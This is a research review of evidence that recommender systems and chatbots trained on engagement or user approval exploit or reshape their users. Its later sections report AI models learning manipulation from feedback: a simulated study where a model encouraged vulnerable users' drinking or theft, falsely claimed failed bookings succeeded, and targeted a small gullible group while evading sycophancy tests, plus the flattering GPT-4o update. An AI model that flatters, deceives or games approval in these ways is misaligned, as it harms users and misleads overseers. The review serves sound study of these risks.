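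Researchers have rarely run a common-menu test of liking itself. In such a test, people would rate the same unfamiliar songs or films, without seeing predictions, before and after a long period with different recommendations. Streaming companies could add one to experiments they already run. For *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix gave eight groups of about a million users different mixtures of titles for five weeks, such as more television series and fewer films for some groups. For *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), it withheld its 2025 improvements to the recommender from a control group. After either experiment, Netflix could spend a few weeks showing everyone the same new titles, chosen without reference to their viewing histories, and ask them to rate what they watched. Their choices would show whether any difference between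 the groups had lasted, and their ratings would help separate a change in liking from better knowledge of what was available.

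## Deployed recommenders: their objectives and the drift they show

Companies that run large recommenders publish papers on how they train these systems. Outsiders can use these papers to work out which systems could have learned to exploit a change in users that increases the system's reward only after weeks.

### What companies train their systems to do

Most deployed recommenders predict immediate reactions. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Jain et al., 2019), a paper from Google, reported that practical systems largely estimate a user's response to a recommendation without considering its effect on later behaviour. Immediate engagement was still a normal objective at Pinterest in 2026. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner et al., 2026) tested new ranking models for Pinterest's search results,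 related images and notifications against control models that optimized only immediate engagement.

Some systems optimize for more than the user's immediate response. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described a reinforcement learning system that picked candidate videos for YouTube from a catalogue of millions. Its reward for each recommendation included the user's later clicks and watch time. The system was only one part of the recommender, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, and Google evaluated it by watch time. Ie and colleagues then tested a system on YouTube's home page that estimated each video's value over the rest of a session, and found that it raised engagement more than recommendations chosen only for their immediate value.

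The training methods made long plans hard to learn. YouTube's engineers had to train on records of what earlier systems had recommended. A full correction would weight each recorded sequence by how likely the new system was to produce it, but this means multiplying together a weight for every recommendation in the sequence, which makes the estimates extremely noisy. Chen and colleagues kept only the weight for the current recommendation. Their system could therefore credit a video with the viewing that followed it, but only by assuming that the older systems would keep choosing the later videos. The live test by Ie and colleagues also estimated the benefit of changing one step at a time. Such a learner could find an item that raises all later clicks, like item B in the earlier worked example. It would have more trouble finding the three-phase plan in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, although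 repeated retraining might build such a plan step by step.

Facebook used reinforcement learning for notifications. In Freitas-Groff's 2021 thread, a commenter called Flodorner pointed to a Facebook paper about this, which made them more concerned about preference change. The choice of method suggested at least some short-term planning, but Flodorner could not tell from the paper whether a myopic method would have worked as well.

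Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has the most explicit long-horizon objective. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained a system to shorten the time until users next open the app. With a discount factor of 0.95 per visit, the present and all future visits together have 20 times the weight of the present visit alone. After about 100 days, people using the app with this system opened it 0.45% more often than people using a version tuned by a standard method, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Kuaishou then fully launched the system.

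This learner has narrow control over what people see. Eight other models predict immediate reactions, such as watch time, likes and comments, and the learner only sets how much each prediction counts in the ranking. It could learn to favour videos that people are likely to comment on if that made them return sooner, but it could not select videos for their effect on viewers' opinions unless the predicted reactions happened to identify such videos.

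The gains at Kuaishou grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply for 20. Gradual changes in users could explain the rise, but so could a system that was still learning, and Cai and colleagues did not try to separate the two.

Long-term objectives have since become more common. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, developed a podcast recommender for Spotify that optimizes outcomes over weeks or months. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system trained on the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a video's creator. *SaFRO* (2026) tests reinforcement learning aimed at user satisfaction in Kuaishou's search engine and compares it with methods aimed at retention.

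Companies also use longer-term measures to choose which models to launch than they use to train them. In *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou's main criteria were total time in the app and seven-day retention. A company can therefore choose a model that learns only from immediate reactions because of what its users do days later.

### The nearest case to a reward for changing users

Pinterest has published the objective that comes closest to rewarding a change in users. Wang and colleagues argue that people keep using the platform partly because they find new uses for it, so they added a reward for engagement outside a user's established interests. The system represents those interests as clusters of similar images. It treats an image as new if its similarity to every cluster is below 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. A user's engagement with a new image counts double in training.

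In a live test, this raised saves on the home feed by 0.42% and time spent by 0.15%. The share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. But a user's first save of a garden picture does not show that the recommender created the interest, since the user may have loved gardens for years or may just have moved house. The reward also depends on immediate engagement with the new image, so training does not favour images that slowly create a taste.

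Google researchers found that serendipitous recommendations on a platform with billions of users change "user states" and improve the long-term experience, according to *Minmin Chen*, Google Research's page about one of the researchers. They measured the long-term experience by how many users the platform converted, so users may have moved from occasional to regular use rather than changed their tastes.

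No company appears to have published a test of whether a long-horizon recommender increased engagement by changing its users' preferences. The published trials compare engagement under two systems, and an increase could come from a better match to existing tastes, a stronger habit or a new taste.

### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

One field experiment found a lasting change in users' behaviour that probably came from a change in the recommender. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang study a campaign against late-night viewing on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For eight days in the spring of 2022, the platform gave these clips a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random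 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 others. About 18% of the treated group received a clip, against 2% of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the many people who never received a clip. Among those who received one because of the boost, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%.

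The effect outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. This is a large response to at most one boosted clip on a platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. Because it rarely showed them celebrity videos, their ordinary behaviour produced little data that could correct the estimate. The boosted clips produced that data, the recommender updated, and the feed stayed different after the boost ended. On this account, the boost revealed an interest the users already had and did not change their tastes.

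The mix of videos in the feed changed for weeks. Games' share of recommendations rose about 4%, for example, while books' share fell more than 2%. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos were already seeing before the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that neither persuasion nor novelty explains this pattern. If the clips had persuaded people to value late-night entertainment, the effect should have faded after the campaign, and if people had enjoyed the clips as a novelty, the effect should have been mainly on the clips themselves.

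The clips might also have acted as advertisements that made people want celebrity videos. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the system recommended from the proportion of recommended videos that people played. If the clips had created a new desire for celebrity videos, that proportion should have risen more in categories related to celebrities. It rose in almost every category, but not significantly more in those. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change. This is evidence against the idea that the clips made people more attached to the whole app, though the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully rule it out.

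The evidence for their account has gaps. In the weeks after the campaign, the celebrity category's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6%, much less than the share for games did. If the system had learned about celebrities, that share should have risen more. The effect seemed largest for users who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The published standard errors appear to treat each day of a person's use as an independent observation, which makes small shifts in the feed look more certain than they are. The rise in total use holds up, because it would still be about 4.5 standard errors from zero if each person counted only once.

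Habit is a more plausible explanation for the lasting extra viewing than Luo and colleagues allow. They reject it because a habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos. But people may watch different things at 2 a.m. than at noon, so a habit of opening the app at night could change the mix too. Such a habit would also explain why the lasting effect was much larger at night. The platform could have tested whether habit or the recommender's learning was responsible by restoring the recommender's earlier estimates for half of the treated users once the campaign ended. If the recommender's learning had caused the extra viewing, those users would have stopped watching more.

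*ConAlign* (2026), a paper from Kuaishou, describes a training method that corrects for the influence of past recommendations on the data. In a live test, the method increased the number of daily users by 0.069% (confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%). Kuaishou offers a similar explanation for this gain, attributing it to latent interests that the old training had suppressed. The reported results, which cover return visits, viewing and the variety of content, are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

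A new recommender can also increase engagement while narrowing what people see. When Kuaishou deployed the model described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, likes, comments and other interactions rose, but views of videos the system had little data on fell by 44.7% in the main app.

### Accounts with no tastes to change

Audits with scripted accounts replace the person with software that follows fixed rules about what to watch, so any drift in the feed comes from the recommender system.

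In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 such accounts through US servers. Most accounts first used search to find 25 videos on an assigned topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked them. After a day's pause, each account spent about an hour a day on TikTok's "For You" feed. A language model used descriptions and audio transcripts to classify whether each video matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos in full and skipped the rest after a second or two.

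The first 32 accounts started with videos on both cooking and a polarizing topic. Their feeds soon showed almost nothing but cooking, even after the researchers gave the accounts another 25 videos on the polarizing topic. The next 32 accounts started with the polarizing topic alone but also watched any cooking videos that TikTok offered. The table shows how many videos on the polarizing topic each group of eight accounts received in 15 days.

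| Topic | Videos received | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | The topic almost never appeared, and cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few videos appeared early, then cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | The topic grew at first, then cooking overtook it after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | The topic stayed ahead of cooking throughout |

Cooking is popular on TikTok, which may explain part of this pattern. But vaccination and US politics had similarly popular hashtags and very different results, so Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity explains all of it.

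Accounts that supported one side in US politics received mostly videos from that side, and the balance did not drift. The last four accounts watched both sides equally but received mostly left-leaning videos, whose share of political videos rose from roughly 85% to 90% over nine days in January 2026. Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events may have contributed. Earlier audits of TikTok had found a push towards the right, so neither result establishes a permanent tendency.

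For three of the four topics, the audit found drift away from extreme content. However, this result depends on the script, and an audit that uses scripted accounts can't detect a feedback loop that works by changing the viewer. The accounts liked every cooking video they saw throughout the audit. A person who became absorbed in flat-earth theories might have started to skip the recipes, which would have given TikTok a reason to show fewer of them.

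Studies of YouTube also conflict. According to Pecher and colleagues, early studies found that following a chain of recommendations led towards extreme content, while more recent ones found that it led towards moderate and popular videos. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) studied YouTube with "counterfactual bots", which share a viewing history and then behave differently. Any systematic difference between their later recommendations must come from how the bots behaved after the shared history.

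Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used a similar design to study how well TikTok users can get rid of a topic. They built up an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting on one account, then copied its viewing history to several new ones. Some copies skipped videos on the topic, while others watched them and then pressed "Not Interested", which TikTok hides in the share menu. Both signals reduced the number of videos on the topic, and the button usually worked better.

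After 200 videos, some of the copies began watching the topic again. In many cases it came to dominate their feeds again, though less often for betting than for cooking or fitness. The same might happen to a person who had tried to give up betting videos and then watched a few. Their viewing records would show a return to betting videos that the feed had partly caused. The experiment does not prove that TikTok had remembered the old interest, because the comparison accounts, which lacked that history, skipped every video. A new account that started watching betting videos might have received just as many.

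### Amazon's barrier to exit

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) looks for signs that Amazon's recommender made its users' preferences harder to change, using about 51 million book ratings from 1998 to 2018. It measures barrier to exit, which *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) defines as the effort a user must make before a system recognizes that their preferences have changed.

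The calculation scores each reader's interest in a category for each period by multiplying each book's rating by how well the book fits the category and adding the results. A reader counts as having changed preferences when this score goes from more than two standard deviations above the reader's recent average to more than two below it. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between. For example, if a reader's thresholds for thrillers stay at 12 and 4, and the scores run 13, 9, 8, 6, 3, the barrier is 9 + 8 + 6 = 23. A reader who took longer to lose interest would have a higher barrier.

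Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over two decades, after allowing for how many ratings people gave. The trend would fit a recommender that kept offering people more of what they used to like. But the data include neither the recommendations nor a comparison group of readers without a recommender, so we can't tell whether Amazon's system caused the trend. People might have changed their reading more gradually for other reasons. The long-term trend is also less certain because there were few observations from the early years.

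The sample is a more serious problem. Only about 50,000 people had a measurable barrier, roughly 0.3% of the 15 million in the data. (The paper gives 0.1%, apparently because it divides by the number of ratings.) All of them had rated more than 20 books and changed their preferences by this definition. Anyone whose preferences never changed has no score, so the measure would leave out any readers Amazon's system had trapped completely. Rystrøm accepts that the study provides no "smoking gun".

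Rystrøm also cites a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens, in which Nguyen and colleagues found that the variety of films users encountered fell slightly over time. It fell less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who did not.

### Would the influence be lost in noise?

Freitas-Groff expected any gain from changing people to be lost in noise, and thought it would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

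Whether noise hides an effect depends on the number of people in the test. Suppose a platform gives two models to two equal groups, and their average outcomes differ by d standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. The first number in the brackets comes from the significance level and the second from the 80% chance of detection. The group sizes below are new calculations from this standard formula, and the studies themselves do not report them.

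| Effect (SD) | People needed in each group | An effect of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,090 | Change in political opinions after switching on X's algorithm |
| 0.057 | 4,800 | Rise in late-night use during the sleep campaign |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | Upper limit for polarization in the Facebook experiments |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | Rise in total use during the sleep campaign |
| 0.003 | 1.7 million | A tenth of the Facebook limit |

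Large platforms have more than enough users for any of these. When Kuaishou tested its new creator-relationship system on its live-streaming feed, more than 20 million people had the system and about 80 million did not. By the same reasoning, groups of that size could detect an effect of about 0.0007 SD. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou treats a change of 0.01% in seven-day retention as statistically significant.

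These tests normally measure engagement, not opinions. If an opinion shift of 0.03 SD raised engagement by 0.003 SD, the test would need 1.7 million people in each group to detect the increase, which is still feasible. The company could then launch the model with higher engagement without knowing that it had shifted opinions.

The effect would have to appear before the test ended. Pinterest's home-feed experiments ran for three to four weeks, with 1.5% of traffic. One change, a penalty for images that people opened and quickly closed, improved the overall figures at first, but longer measurement showed that it was reducing engagement and return visits among less regular users. Wang and colleagues then redesigned it.

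Freitas-Groff's argument about existing tastes holds up better. A/B tests select for total engagement, and candidate models probably differ mostly in how well they serve existing tastes. Suppose that, across candidates, the engagement gained by serving existing tastes has ten times the standard deviation of the engagement gained by changing people, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. When a company picks the model with the highest total, only about 1% of the expected gain then comes from changing people, because the variances differ by a factor of 100. A/B tests would then select only weakly for influence, unless the same content was both immediately engaging and influential.

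Learning which recommendation changed someone is much harder than detecting that a whole model did. Suppose a person sees 200 posts a day for 50 days, and together these shift an outcome by 0.12 SD. If every post contributes equally, each has one ten-thousandth of the effect. An experiment that varied one post per person would need 100 million times as many people as one that measured the combined effect, or about 109 billion in each group. A learner can reduce the number needed by pooling similar posts, but it then learns the effect of a type of content rather than a single post. Some items may also have far more than an equal share of the effect, as the sleep clips did.

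Cai and colleagues also say it is hard to divide the credit for a return visit between individual videos, which is one reason their system sets general ranking weights. Pinterest's engineers do part of this credit assignment themselves. They searched about a thousand candidate signals for behaviour that predicts whether occasional users will become regular ones, and found that saving images and exploring related ones in depth were among the best predictors. They then trained the ranking models to encourage such behaviour and tested the results on live users. If changing people's tastes made them return more often, this process could favour such changes even though no ranking model had linked a return visit to the image that caused it.

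## Language models trained on users' approval

Companies build a chatbot by training a language model to predict text, then training it further to give answers that people prefer. At first, they relied mostly on paid annotators for the second step, who judged answers by written guidelines. OpenAI and Meta have also used the reactions of ordinary users, which cost nothing to collect. This creates the same loop as in a feed. The chatbot answers, users rate the answer or come back the next day, and engineers train the next version on that data.

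A recommender can only choose among existing items, but a language model writes its answer for one person, who may have just described their worries or opinions. The model may also have notes from earlier conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that having this information makes users easier to exploit than annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what wins approval on average. If users judge the answers themselves, it can learn what wins approval from each kind of user.

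Approval can rise because a model gives answers the user already prefers or because the user becomes easier to please. Suppose a user would rate an honest review of their business plan 5 out of 10 and a flattering one 7. A model that switches to flattery gains 2 points without changing the user. If the user rates the same flattering review 9 after a year of flattery, the user has become easier to please. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of this second possibility, which it calls "preference laundering", but gives an argument and no evidence that it happens. A common-menu test could detect it by having two groups use different models for some months and then rate the same answers.

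### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues were the first to show in a controlled experiment that training on user approval can produce manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. It talked with other language models, which played users and rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.

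A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. Unlike older methods, it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question, so it suits the feedback that users leave. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
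|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a temptation, such as drinking or theft, and rewards encouragement | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and feels good afterwards if they do | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
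| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery was considering taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested ways to avoid being noticed. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

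At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore used background notes to describe some therapy users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Only the gullible or dependent users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they were 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while it continued to give everyone else sound advice.

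Training on users' ratings can teach a model to treat vulnerable users differently even if they make up only 2% of users. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while the others rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 7.90, and one that encourages everyone averages 2.14. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users averages 8.02. This is only 0.12 higher than giving everyone sound advice, but no user gives a lower rating.

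The model learned to target vulnerable users even without reading that they were gullible. In one variant, the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It made more mistakes in this variant, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

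Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data. Both had limited success. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts support, often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original model did.

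### What the simulation leaves open

No real person took part, and parts of the set-up were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. Williams and colleagues reply that a few real users who reward bad answers would be enough. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and others, adds some support. It found a milder version of the problem, in which trained models misled real people into approving wrong answers.

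*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which also used simulated audiences, notes that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, so training on their feedback might do less harm. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well simulated users stand in for real ones. They had 530 people compare four chatbots, then had a language model play each person. On average, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as the real people did. But even when the model was given a person's own conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as real people did. This makes the evidence from simulated training more believable for a general drift towards flattery than for precise targeting, which depends on how individuals react.

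In most of the settings, the model pleases users as they are. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in preferences. The advice setting comes closest to tampering. Training there used the average rating over two turns, so the model could be rewarded for a first reply that changed what the user did next. But the user only took an action with a pleasant result, which the researchers had written into the simulation, and the user's tastes stayed the same. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the models did not become noticeably more harmful. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a competent long-horizon learner would do.

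### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' approval. People using Meta AI can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to an answer they like, and about one answer in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on a million recorded answers to predict which would get hearts. They trained three versions of a larger Llama model, each rewarded for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and varied the weight given to hearts. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

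| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the third row. The gain is also less certain than it looks, because a million baseline answers earn only about 1,000 hearts. The published margin of error (19% to 37%) treats every prompt as independent, though one user may give many hearts.

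The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. This fits a finding in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) that language models asked to write for engagement add claims and explicit reasoning, while real users' engagement is more closely associated with emotional expression. Users' heart reactions gave Meta's model information about them that it would otherwise have got wrong.

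The goodbyes arose because people often add a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. This is good evidence that the training was myopic, since rewarding hearts over a whole conversation would have favored keeping it going.

Han and colleagues' results therefore show a model satisfying preferences people already have. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user's attachment might well grow over time. But the published results compare only overall rates of hearts, and do not show whether people became more likely to give a heart to the same answer.

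### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that it flattered them. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on 28 April.

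OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It published no comparison with a version that lacked only the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

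OpenAI employees gave a more definite account to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Teams at the company concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But the new signal can't fully explain the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates, including that one, had been too sycophantic.

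OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Early versions that relied heavily on such signals showed little improvement in science or reasoning.

Users' approval also influenced which version OpenAI released. The company compared several candidates in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of the version it later released and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version validated users and prolonged conversations too readily. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the other results.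 Fortune noted that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users.

The episode shows a company selecting a model that appealed to users' existing preferences, at least in a short test. The tendency to return daily is more ambiguous, because people might enjoy the answers or might have started to depend on the chatbot. OpenAI has published nothing that would distinguish between these explanations. The quick backlash doesn't do so either, since the people who complain in public may differ from those who give a thumbs up.

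Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It did not promise to stop training on user feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

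### Ratings from people who came back, and people who came to believe

An experiment by Kirk and colleagues rules out one explanation for the appeal of flattery. In 2023, 1,500 people rated answers from a range of chatbots. The researchers trained one model on everyone's ratings and another that also adapted to each individual. In 2025, 530 of the raters talked with both models and with two others that had no such training, without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the two trained models 4.3 and 5.8 points above the basic model.

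The trained models scored about half a point higher for sycophancy on a 10-point scale. Among answers of equal length and otherwise similar style, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more points of approval. If that association is causal, sycophancy raised the trained models' approval by about 1.1 points. More specific, tailored content raised it by about twice as much, so sycophancy was only part of what people liked.

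People already rewarded sycophancy, and these models could not have made their raters easier to please beforehand. The models were trained on ratings of other chatbots, and participants first used them in a session that averaged 52 minutes.

The same participants provide a rough check on whether two years of chatbot use had changed what they wanted. The share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When the researchers showed them their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. However, people easily agree with their own words, and the study had no comparison group. People's ratings may also change while their descriptions of what they want stay the same.

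*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to showing that a change in the user can raise approval. It analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated. Software flagged those in which the chatbot might distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or making a personal decision for them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. They also did so more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but less often when they appeared to have acted against their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret.

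People who have been persuaded of something false may therefore still approve of the conversation. But this is a change in what they believe rather than in what they want, and the data are correlational. Someone who arrives wanting support for a theory might both accept the chatbot's version of it and rate the conversation highly, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a sceptical reply. The share of rated conversations that were flagged rose between late 2024 and late 2025, which could reflect a change in the model, in its users or in which users left ratings.

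Training does not have to follow users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, the software that scores answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The preference model was less favourable to them than users' raw ratings were, but it did not reliably discourage them.

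### From thumbs to return visits

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came to do. It said OpenAI had changed how it used feedback but did not describe the change. It also said the company tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

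Commercial pressure worked against efforts to reduce sycophancy. Making the model less sycophantic had reduced engagement, according to Platformer, and OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to raise it again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the company set an internal goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in December Altman asked staff to make better use of user signals.

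Optimizing over a longer period can discourage flattery, just as it can discourage clickbait, if people tire of it and leave. But rewarding return visits also rewards making users dependent, and rewarding long-term satisfaction also rewards lowering their standards. When the reward is a thumbs-up on a single answer, there is little time for either effect to develop.

Kuaishou uses return visits as a reward in training its video feed. OpenAI has not said that it does the same, and for a chatbot this would be hard. Han and colleagues would like to explore retention as a signal. They chose hearts partly because people whose answers earned more hearts on the first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Predicting retention directly was much harder because it is so distant from any particular answer.

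## Experiments on people who talk with AI models

Researchers have tested whether chatbots change their users by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, or to none, and comparing their answers afterwards. Most of these experiments measure attitudes, beliefs or intentions within minutes of a conversation, and a few measure them again in the same people weeks or months later. Few of the experiments test whether a change would also raise the system's score, as Russell's argument requires.

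### Minutes of conversation and weeks of a feed

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest persuasion experiments so far. They instructed 19 language models to argue for particular positions on 707 political issues, and had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of the models about one issue. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100. After conversations of about nine minutes, agreement in the average condition was 9.4 points higher than in a control group. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking with the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading its message.

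By comparison, seven weeks with X's algorithm changed the share of people who gave certain answers to political questions by 4.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The chatbot figures are points on a scale, so the two measures are not equivalent. The chatbots were also instructed to persuade and had only one issue to discuss. Still, no feed experiment has moved opinion as far as the chatbots did in as little time.

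Opinions of political candidates moved less. In an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump, and Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards Harris (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear (Nature Asia, 2025).

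Chatbots also persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that a chatbot conversation raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. But people spent more time with the chatbots, which typically wrote more than 600 words, than with the video, which lasted a minute at most.

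Much of the change fades. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports that about a third of the effect remained in the election experiment. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months after they had talked with an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

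If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would remain after five months. In the later study, about 14% remained after at least that long. The studies used different models and issues, but they suggest that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. But people see a feed every day, and many also use a chatbot every day. We don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

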